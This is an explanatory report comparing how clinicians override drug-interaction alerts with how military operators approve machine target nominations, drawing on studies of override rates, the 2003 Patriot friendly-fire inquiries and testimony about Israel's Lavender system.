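# Drug-warning overrides and weapon approvals: two failures of human review of machine outputs

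## What do drug-interaction alerts and weapon supervision ask a person to do?

A drug-interaction alert warns a prescriber that the drug being ordered may interact harmfully with another the patient takes. Hospitals and clinics build these alerts into the software doctors use to order medicines. Armed forces use software that searches radar, video or phone data and proposes treating a person, object or radar track as a target. This proposal is called a target nomination, and in most systems that armies describe publicly, a person decides what to do about it.

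In both jobs, a person reviews a machine's output, and the institution relies on that person to catch the machine's mistakes. Observers describe nearly opposite habits, however. Clinicians dismiss most of the warnings they see, while people who supervise targeting systems and automated weapons reportedly approve almost everything. Whether that contrast is real depends a good deal on what each reviewer sees on the screen and what each button does.

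### One alert, from order to override

A doctor may want to prescribe the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole to a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which raises the risk of bleeding. To detect such interactions, the ordering software pairs the new drug with each drug on the patient's medication list and looks up each pair in a commercial database. First DataBank, one of the main American suppliers of these databases, grades interactions as contraindicated, severe, intermediate or mild, and the hospital chooses which grades trigger a warning.

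*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) describes the drug-interaction alert used at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. The alert opened in a window when a doctor tried to sign a batch of orders, and it blocked all further work until the doctor responded. It named only the categories of the two drugs, so the doctor had to click "Details" to learn which drugs they were and how severe the interaction might be. The "Erase Order" button cancelled the new drug, and the "Override" button closed the window and let the order go ahead. The software did not prompt the doctor to stop the older drug instead, which is sometimes better.

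The same window also showed warnings about allergies and duplicate orders, all in one font and colour. A single order could trigger as many as 18 alerts. In the five months before the hospital changed its settings, about a quarter of roughly 242,000 medication orders triggered at least one alert.

Other hospitals use variants of this design. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected a year of alerts from ten American sites. They note that "hard stops", alerts that a user cannot bypass, are rare even for severe interactions. Many systems instead invite the prescriber to give a reason, usually from a list. The lists at the ten sites ran from three entries to a hundred, and some included reasons that made no sense for an interaction, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", because the hospital used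 one list for every type of medication alert. Only two of the ten sites required a reason.

Requiring a reason for an override may not achieve much. The Veterans Affairs hospitals required one for critical alerts, and *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* found that 53% of the responses were "no reason provided". In a hospital, a pharmacist can read the reason when verifying the order, before the patient gets the drug. The same study rated only 20% of the reasons for critical alerts as useful to the pharmacist.

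An override in these data is a click on a button, and the doctor's response to the warning can range from contempt to full acceptance. A doctor who overrides the warfarin warning may then cut the warfarin dose and test the patient's blood more often, which can be good medicine. Wright and colleagues found that the most common kind of reason for an override was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions. In nearly 12,000 cases the prescriber overrode the alert while agreeing with it, for example by saying they would stop the other drug. The promised step may not have followed, because at nearly all the sites the prescriber had to order it separately. Erased orders are ambiguous too, since Knight and colleagues could not tell whether doctors who erased an order entered it again afterwards.

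### One nomination, from data to strike

Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, has the best-documented current workflow on the military side. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reconstructs that workflow from public demonstrations, interviews and company documents.

US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including satellite images and drone video. Computer-vision models scan the feeds and draw a yellow box around each potential target. The models also give each detection a confidence score, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a detected target and compare the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time to strike,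 distance and fuel. The software ranks these options. An officer authorises the strike or refers it to someone more senior. After the strike, the user watches the effects through the same feeds.

So people can make at least two decisions about a nomination, whether the label is right and whether to attack. Both happen quickly and involve few people. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion that had used more than 2,000, and CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. The explainer also maintains that this speed need not reduce rigour or judgement. That may be true, but its figures cover speed and staffing, and don't include the share of machine detections that analysts rejected.

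The way a military sets up the software determines how much work is left for a person. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a 2026 report for the defence publisher Janes, relays a Palantir representative's example in which the platform sends a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

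Official demonstrations reveal little about the information a reviewer works from. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes the reviewer's position more concretely, using an invented case. A phone enters an area under surveillance and sends a text, which software intercepts and translates as containing the words "launching soon". The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, exactly the threshold for classing someone as a member of the enemy force. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the score. The analyst cannot read the dialect, the duty translator is away, and the evidence includes social media posts, contacts and camera sightings. The analyst looks at some of it, skips the rest and confirms the score. Command quickly approves and sends a drone. Its software picks out men loading crates, and the analyst urgently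 recommends a strike. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, wrote the story as a warning, so it isn't evidence of how often reviews go this way.

### Approving each shot, or only stopping one

In the Maven workflow, a person must act before anything is fired. Some weapons can also be set to fire unless a person intervenes. Two American air defence systems, the Army's ground-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis, can work either way. Each uses radar to find and track incoming aircraft and missiles, and guides interceptor missiles towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems' operating modes, which are nearly equivalent but have different names.

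| Function | Patriot | Aegis | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Manual identification | Judges each radar track and labels it, for instance as friend, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Automatic identification mode | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Works from labels that the software assigns |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine | Must order each engagement |
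| Automatic engagement | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine | Can halt an engagement |

A "doctrine" on Aegis is a set of rules that the crew can switch on. SM stands for Standard Missile, the interceptor. IFF (identification friend or foe) is an electronic query meant to identify friendly aircraft.

If an operator does nothing, whether because they are distracted, unsure or asleep, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches a missile in automatic mode. The power to stop a launch is only as useful as the operator's chance of noticing a mistake and acting on it in time, and against a ballistic missile that time is very short. Army guidance from 2002 nevertheless made automatic engagement Patriot's default, partly because there was so little time. The Navy relied more on its crews, and several sailors worked on identifying a track even when Aegis was in an autonomous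 mode.

Identification and engagement are separate functions, so an operator in semi-automatic mode may be approving a launch against an aircraft that only the software has labelled hostile. The drop-track doctrine on Aegis acts even earlier. It removes tracks from the display when they match preset criteria for clutter such as weather, so nobody at the console sees the removal or can object to it.

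American policy does not require human approval of every shot. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. For all of these weapons, the department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it leaves open what is appropriate. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the directive's 2012 version, pointed out that the department's policy never uses the phrase "human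 in the loop", which people often assume is the rule. The vocabulary remains unsettled, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that it needs an update.

By this measure, the doctor facing a pop-up resembles the operator in semi-automatic mode, because the patient doesn't get the drug until somebody clicks.

### What an override does

An override is a human decision against the machine's output, and it has opposite physical results in prescribing and weapon supervision. A doctor overrides a drug alert by prescribing despite the warning, so the patient receives the drug. An officer overrides a target nomination by rejecting it or, in automatic mode, halting the engagement, which prevents the strike.

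This makes raw override rates misleading to compare. If a hospital's doctors override nine alerts in ten and a weapon crew overrides no target nominations, the potentially harmful act goes ahead nearly every time in both places, even though the doctors look defiant and the crew looks docile.

Prescribers overrode 91% of drug-interaction alerts at the ten sites Wright and colleagues studied. There is no comparable count for weapons, where the claim of near-universal approval rests on testimony, accident inquiries and experiments. If that claim is right, people with the same formal task of checking a machine almost always go against it when prescribing drugs and almost never when approving weapons. Neither habit is a failure in itself, because a doctor is right to override a worthless warning and an officer is right to approve a correct nomination.

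### Names for what goes wrong

Alert fatigue is the usual name for the clinical problem in which people pay less attention to alerts, including important ones, because they get too many or because too few of them matter. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety website, cites a hospital whose intensive-care monitors produced 187 warnings per patient per day. It also says that most alerts from drug-ordering systems are clinically unimportant and that clinicians should usually ignore them. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove fatigue without some evidence about the alerts that deserved attention.

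In military discussions, the usual term is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A person may follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He admitted that he grew so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

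Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. Someone has it if their navigation app once led them into a traffic jam and they have trusted their own worse guesses ever since. To an observer it can look just like alert fatigue, since both end in a dismissed output, but the averse person may have read the advice carefully and disbelieved it, whereas the fatigued person has stopped reading.

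Nominal approval, by contrast, describes the check rather than the checker's state of mind. An approval is nominal when someone formally gives it but nothing they do could have found an error. John Hawley, who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, wrote in a 2017 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that the role left to humans in such systems can be hard to prepare for and to perform. Kahn and colleagues report his conclusion that a semi-automatic weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. They note that in some of Patriot's friendly-fire accidents of 2003, a person did confirm the engagement, but the track carried the wrong identity. Poor training and automation bias are common causes of nominal approval, but a conscientious reviewer's approval can be nominal too. The analyst in the Airwars story could have spent the whole three minutes on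 the intercepted text and still had no way to spot a mistranslation.

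## How often do clinicians override drug-interaction alerts, and how often are they right?

Clinicians override about four in five drug-interaction alerts. The best current estimate comes from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), a preprint that reviews 44 studies, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). That interval is for the average, so a single hospital's rate can easily fall outside it. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, and Wright and colleagues' 91% is near the top of that range.

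Older reviews found a similar range. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies published between 2000 and early 2019, in which override rates for interaction alerts ranged from about 56% to 96%. In one of those studies, which used data from the last three months of 2000, doctors were already overriding about nine in ten high-severity interaction alerts.

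It is far less clear how many of these overrides were mistakes. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

### Why override rates differ

Override rates vary partly because studies count different alerts. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software sorted interactions into three levels. For a life-threatening pair, the doctor had to stop the other drug before going on. The least serious pairs produced a notice that needed no response. Doctors could override only the middle level, and they overrode 60% of those alerts. The practices had also spent years removing false alarms from their database. A hospital that shows the same pop-up for every listed pair could easily have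 a higher override rate with the same doctors.

Override rates also vary by setting. In one study covered by Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards.

A change of software can have just as large an effect. Two other studies in that review come from intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Clinicians there overrode 56% of interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. The hospital later replaced its in-house ordering system with a commercial one that produced roughly five times as many alerts, and by 2016–17 the override rate was 92%. Reviewers judged 84% of the overrides appropriate in the first period and 82% in the second. The two studies didn't cover identical sets of alerts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a rising override rate doesn't necessarily mean clinicians' judgement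 is getting worse.

Clinicians often override even the most severe alerts. At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, doctors who receive a "very severe" alert must type a reason and confirm it with a password. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) found that they still overrode 88.2% of these alerts. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) studied an American academic health centre with a new ordering system, where clinicians overrode 87% of the highest-severity alerts and 96% of other high-priority ones.

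### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers usually judge whether an override was right by applying written criteria to the patient's records. The alert alone isn't enough, because most alerts are triggered by a pair of drugs and take little account of the patient. *Drug-drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024), a study of three Australian hospitals, distinguishes potential interactions from clinically relevant ones, which could harm a particular patient given their clinical profile. Basic alert software detects potential interactions, and the reviewer must determine which were clinically relevant.

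Reviewers applying the same criteria within a study usually reach the same verdicts. Poly and colleagues report kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. However, different research teams use different criteria.

Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. A physician and a pharmacist screened these mainly by drug pair. They classed an override as inappropriate if the combination raised the risk of certain dangers, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome (a toxic excess of the brain chemical serotonin). They classed 338 overrides (68.2%) as appropriate.

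A pharmacist then read the records of those 338 cases to check whether the doctors had done what they said they would. A doctor who had promised to monitor the patient had to order the test within a set period, such as three days for methotrexate or three weeks for the clotting test used with warfarin. The reason "Patient has already tolerated combination" counted only if five half-lives of the newer drug had passed (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug). Doctors had followed through in 214 of the 338 cases. They had promised monitoring in 121 cases but had done it in only 43 of them.

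In this sample, 68% of overrides were appropriate if the drug pair only had to be defensible, and 43% were if the doctor also had to carry out the promised precaution. The sample came from the doctors who overrode alerts most often, so neither figure describes the average doctor.

A second study, led by Slight's co-author Karen Nanji, makes the problem look worse. It analyzed outpatient medication alerts of all types over the same three years. *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*, a trade-press report from HealthExec, gives the total as 157,483 alerts, 15.8% of them for drug-drug interactions. That share comes to almost exactly the number of interaction alerts in Slight's paper, and the override rate was 60.2% in both, so these are almost certainly the same alerts. But in Nanji's study, as Poly and colleagues tabulate it, reviewers judged only 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate,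 compared with 68% in Slight's. Slight's team had sampled the heaviest overriders, which if anything should have made their result the worse of the two. The gap therefore probably comes from the criteria used to judge the overrides, and any single figure for "inappropriate overrides" should be treated with caution.

### From 3% inappropriate to over 90%

The 3.2% at the bottom of O'Sullivan and colleagues' range probably comes from Leuven, where software generated 38,409 very severe alerts over two years. Hospital pharmacists later reviewed 14,320 of the overrides. For 96.8% of them, the pharmacists judged the interaction irrelevant or the override justified, so they did nothing. For the other 3.2%, they sent the doctor a recommendation, and doctors accepted about four-fifths of these recommendations.

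The way the software triggered alerts explains the low figure. It searched for interacting drugs in the seven days before and after each prescription, whether or not the patient would take them together. Half of the very severe alerts concerned two blood thinners, and in most of these cases the doctor was safely replacing one with the other but had to override a warning against combining them. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 such overrides and found 88 cases in which the patient was due to get both drugs, and the doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88.

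Nearly a third of the alerts were for pairs of drugs that can lengthen the QT interval, a measurement on a heart trace. Too long an interval signals a risk of dangerous heart rhythms. The software issued these alerts without using the patient's QT measurement. Doctors often checked the interval themselves and overrode the alert because it was normal or because they were already monitoring it.

Edrees and colleagues' highest-severity alerts are at the other extreme. They covered drug pairs that the health centre had previously designated as hard stops, but clinicians could override them in the new system and did so 193 times in a year. Reviewers judged only one of those overrides appropriate. (PSNet's summary of the study says that 0.5% of the *alerts* were appropriate, which would mean nearly the opposite.) The result is alarming but perhaps not surprising, since reviewers have very few grounds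 for excusing a combination that the institution has already decided should never go through.

Overrides of the health centre's other high-priority alerts were appropriate much more often, at 68.7%. The study's headline figure of 45.4% is misleading because it combines the two groups without adjusting for their sizes. The researchers reviewed all 193 of the highest-severity overrides but only 371 of the 15,125 others, so the highest-severity group makes up a third of the sample but only about 1% of actual overrides. Weighting each group by its actual size raises the appropriate share to roughly 68%.

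The two extremes conflict less than they appear to because the studies reviewed different kinds of alerts. Leuven's pharmacists judged whether a patient needed help now, and most of their alerts concerned drugs that were not actually being combined. Edrees's reviewers examined a short list of drug pairs chosen because they are almost never acceptable. Most overrides in everyday practice seem defensible. The studies can't establish what share are not, but that share appears to be highest among the alerts that matter most.

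### Harm after an override

An inappropriate override breaks a rule but may not harm the patient, and few studies have checked whether it does. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes, and only five of the 23 in Poly and colleagues' older review looked at adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a medicine.

Edrees and colleagues followed 423 overrides after which the patient received the drug, and found 29 adverse drug events, a rate of 6.9%. The rate was 9.4% after overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate and 4.3% after those they judged appropriate. So the reviewers' judgments were associated with harm, but more than nine in ten patients had no detected harm even after an inappropriate override.

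The 2016–17 intensive care study at Brigham and Women's, which covered several types of medication alert, found a wider gap. Adverse events were about six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. But 52 of the 56 events were only possible cases, in which the patient's illness could also have been the cause, and the most common event was a long QT reading. One patient, who had arrived at the hospital with a prolonged QT interval, had a cardiac arrest and died after a clinician overrode a warning about the sedating antidepressant trazodone. The reviewers classed the override as a possible cause.

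None of this shows how much harm clinicians would have prevented by accepting the alerts. Patients whose doctors override severe warnings may well be sicker and have fewer safe options than patients whose doctors accept them. To measure the alerts' effect, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors see the alerts with patients whose doctors don't.

### Do the alerts help patients?

For their 2025 review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada searched the literature from 1990 to the end of 2024 for such comparisons. They accepted only randomised trials and prospective cohort studies with a control group. Although they call the alert software ubiquitous, they found only eight eligible studies, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients in total.

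The alerts changed prescribing somewhat. The odds that a prescriber made the desired change were about twice as high with alerts as without, but the confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 4.27, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. For the adverse interactions the alerts were supposed to prevent, the odds ratio was 0.86, where 1 means no difference. The interval was 0.56 to 1.34, so alerts could have cut the odds by over two-fifths or raised them by a third. Deaths were rare, at 0.14% of patients with alerts and 0.07% without, and chance could explain the difference. One study found that patients with alerts went home three hours sooner, which Holbrook and colleagues call "minor, possibly irrelevant".

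This result shows no benefit, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out. A large Australian study is more discouraging. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, a conference abstract, compares five hospitals in two states before and after a change of system. Three served as controls and moved from paper charts to electronic prescribing with the interaction alerts switched off, so the researchers could separate the effect of the alerts from that of the new software.

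Melissa Baysari of the University of Sydney, whose team ran the study, said in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that the alerts reduced neither clinically relevant interactions nor harm to patients. She now advises hospitals against turning on interaction alerts unless they have a smarter way of selecting them. Her team had great trouble finding hospitals willing to leave them off, because everyone assumed the alerts worked.

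A more favourable review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), examined 69 studies conducted since 2009. Of these, 58 reported better prescribing, and seven of the ten that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. But the review included every kind of alert at the point of prescribing, and it counted how many studies reported a benefit, which gives small studies the same weight as large ones. It is decent evidence that some alerts help. Holbrook's narrower review is a better guide to the standard drug-interaction pop-up, and it gives hospitals little reason for confidence.

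### Is it really alert fatigue?

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for frequent overrides, though researchers have rarely said how they would tell whether a clinician has it. Baysari suspects that dismissing alerts becomes a habit that lets clinicians get through their work, which is plausible for anyone who overrides nine alerts in ten.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews of clinical alerts for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. They found one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue without measuring the alerts' effect on clinicians. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

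Their challenge goes beyond definitions. Suppose clinicians are so worn down that they dismiss alerts unread. They should then dismiss every type at about the same rate, since they no longer notice what each one is about. The worst mistakes would pile up in whichever type most deserved attention. Ray and colleagues test this against Nanji's outpatient study. Poly and colleagues tabulate its results, and these are the figures for six of the alert types:

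| Alert type | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute a preferred drug | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Drug-drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Overrides of drug-interaction alerts were the least often appropriate, tied with overrides of kidney alerts, but clinicians overrode interaction alerts less often than most other types. Ray and colleagues infer that clinicians were responding selectively and may have underestimated interaction alerts in particular, either through misjudgement or because the alerts were unclear about the danger. A hospital should show fewer alerts if its clinicians are tired of irrelevant ones. But if they are misreading important alerts, the hospital should make the severity clearer, and cutting alerts could remove warnings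 that patients need.

This is a good argument against treating a high override rate as proof of fatigue, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what went wrong with interaction alerts. It relies on the 12% figure, whereas Slight and colleagues judged 68% of overrides appropriate for what look like the same alerts. Kidney alerts in the same table also fit the fatigue explanation rather well, since clinicians overrode them often and mostly inappropriately.

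Clinicians who respond differently to different types of alert may still learn that one type is rarely useful and stop reading it. The Leuven data contain a hint of this. Doctors overrode 92.4% of alerts about certain pairs of blood thinners, and pharmacists saw a need to step in after 1.1% of the overrides they reviewed. Doctors overrode alerts about pairs in which one drug makes the body break down the other faster just as often, but pharmacists saw a need to step in after 17.8% of the overrides they reviewed (19 of 107). Doctors were still selective, overriding only 43% of alerts about droperidol or pimozide combined with a macrolide antibiotic.

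Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall in appropriate responses from a baseline, after controlling for other influences such as workload. An appropriate response can be an acceptance or an override, depending on what the patient needed. Suppose clinicians at a hospital respond appropriately to 80% of alerts in the first months of a new system. If that figure later drops to 65% and stays there, while the alerts and the workload remain the same, fatigue is a plausible explanation. A constant override rate of 90% would not indicate fatigue by this measure if the share of appropriate responses also held steady.

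That would be a real improvement on counting clicks, but Ray and colleagues say the idea is hypothetical and needs testing. It also has practical problems. Reviewers would have to spend months checking charts, using criteria that currently vary enough to move the result from 12% to 68%. Most hospitals switched their alerts on years ago, so the baseline may already include tired clinicians. The measure can also miss fatigue where alerts are poor. If nine in ten alerts deserve an override, a doctor who dismisses them all unread still scores 90%.

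Researchers can also ask the clinicians. Newton (2026), writing about alert fatigue among junior doctors, recommends collecting self-reports alongside objective measures. Van De Sijpe and colleagues surveyed doctors at Leuven, and 88% of the 173 whose answers they analysed rated the interaction alerts at least moderately useful. About half recalled changing a prescription because of one in the previous three months. However, only about one in ten of the hospital's doctors replied, and they disagreed about the blood-thinner warning, the alert they saw most. Of those who answered each question, 36% named it the least useful alert and 31% put it among the most useful.

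## How strong is the evidence that weapon supervisors almost never reject machine outputs?

The evidence is thin. No armed force appears to have published how often its personnel reject a machine's target nominations, so there is no weapon figure to compare with the 79.8% override rate for drug-interaction alerts. The available evidence consists of testimony, accident inquiries and inferences from how fast armies strike.

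Somebody could probably calculate how often weapon supervisors reject machine outputs, but outsiders still know very little. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a Palantir application called Target Workbench, in which people planning a strike can confirm or reject the software's detections of civilians nearby. Software that offers those two choices can easily count them. The count would need careful reading, since rejecting a detected civilian removes a reason not to strike. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says the degree of human oversight in the Iran war "remains unclear". As late as November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting.

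The cases that become public are also skewed towards approvals. If a crew accepts a false target and kills somebody, an inquiry follows, but a crew that rejects one usually just carries on with its shift. Rejections become famous only when the stakes are enormous, as with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a warning of incoming American missiles in 1983. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, contrasts Petrov with an American crew that trusted its machine and shot down a friendly aircraft. Even if operators rejected false targets every week, the public would mostly hear about the false targets they accepted.

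### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

That crew was operating an Army Patriot battery during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how Patriot performed there. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and stopped at least eight. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third friendly-fire incident the board counted, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery, so that incident isn't evidence of how Patriot crews treated their machine's outputs.

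The Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, says this happened partly because the profile was very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. With about a minute to decide, they queried the object electronically to find out whether it was friendly, got no reply and fired.

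Several things had gone wrong before that minute. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the query, but it had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the surrounding airspace. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the battery crew had followed procedure and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

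The ministry did not name the firing mode, but its account of a crew deciding to launch fits semi-automatic mode. Writers on military AI often cite the case as an example of automation bias, and Coco stresses that the operators could have overridden the machine. This criticism is only partly fair, because the crew did check the machine's output and the check wrongly supported it. Their approval was close to nominal, since almost nothing available to them could have revealed the error. Waiting could have revealed it, but the Army had trained them to engage early.

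After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Batteries kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker near the supposed target, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

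An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley, who later led the Army's work on operator vigilance, thought the recommendation reflected hindsight bias. Either way, nobody knowingly approved the launch, because an officer didn't realise that an order amounted to approval. So only one of the two shootdowns is a clear case of a crew accepting a wrong identification.

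The Patriot friendly-fire incidents also don't yield a rejection rate. Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, or two out of 11. Judging the crews as reviewers also requires knowing how many false tracks they saw and declined to shoot at. Two wrong engagements could mean that the crews rejected 98 of 100 false tracks, or that they saw only two and rejected neither. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, but it did not report how often the software labelled one hostile.

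### What the Army and the Navy taught their crews

The inquiries are much better evidence of what the Army wanted from its crews. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense against a barrage of missiles, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Besides trust in the software, it blamed identification equipment that had already performed badly in many exercises, and data links so poor that a battery could be "very much alone".

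Hawley and Anna Mares criticised the training more harshly in a 2006 Army Research Laboratory report. Kahn and colleagues quote them as saying that the Army emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". The Army had already admitted some of this in a briefing. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), it said that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had atrophied.

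Hawley traces the problem to the 1991 Gulf War. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. During the war, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army was very pleased with it. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley's 1992 paper warning about overreliance on automation had little effect. In 2004, after the shootdowns, the general in charge of air defence training asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it hasn't lengthened the training much.

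The Navy taught its Aegis crews to be more suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a 1991 training manual which warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might well be malfunctioning. If a contact did not reply, the crew should send as many aircraft as possible to investigate. That was a healthier approach than the Army's, but the manual also told crews to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and it still had not replied correctly. A crew following this rule with one minute to decide would probably have fired at the Tornado too. Suspicion of the machine can also be dangerous. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that the system had correctly identified as civilian.

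Kahn and colleagues compared Army and Navy crews using manuals, staffing and default settings. Their evidence makes it likely that Army crews rejected fewer machine outputs than Navy crews, but they give no count of rejections for either.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known testimony about approval concerns Lavender, Israeli software that combines data about people in Gaza to estimate who belongs to Hamas. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and The Guardian published accounts from Israeli intelligence sources, who said Lavender marked 37,000 Palestinian men as potential targets in the first weeks of the war. They said analysts acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each man before approving him as a target. The +972 account also gave a known error rate of about 10%. If that rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked around 3,700 men.

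The Israeli military denied the central claim. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its output was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also say that such tools are used at a very early stage, after which senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examine the recommendations. Mimran adds that the lawyers and commanders at times reject machine-proposed targets, but "at times" could mean one in three or one in a thousand.

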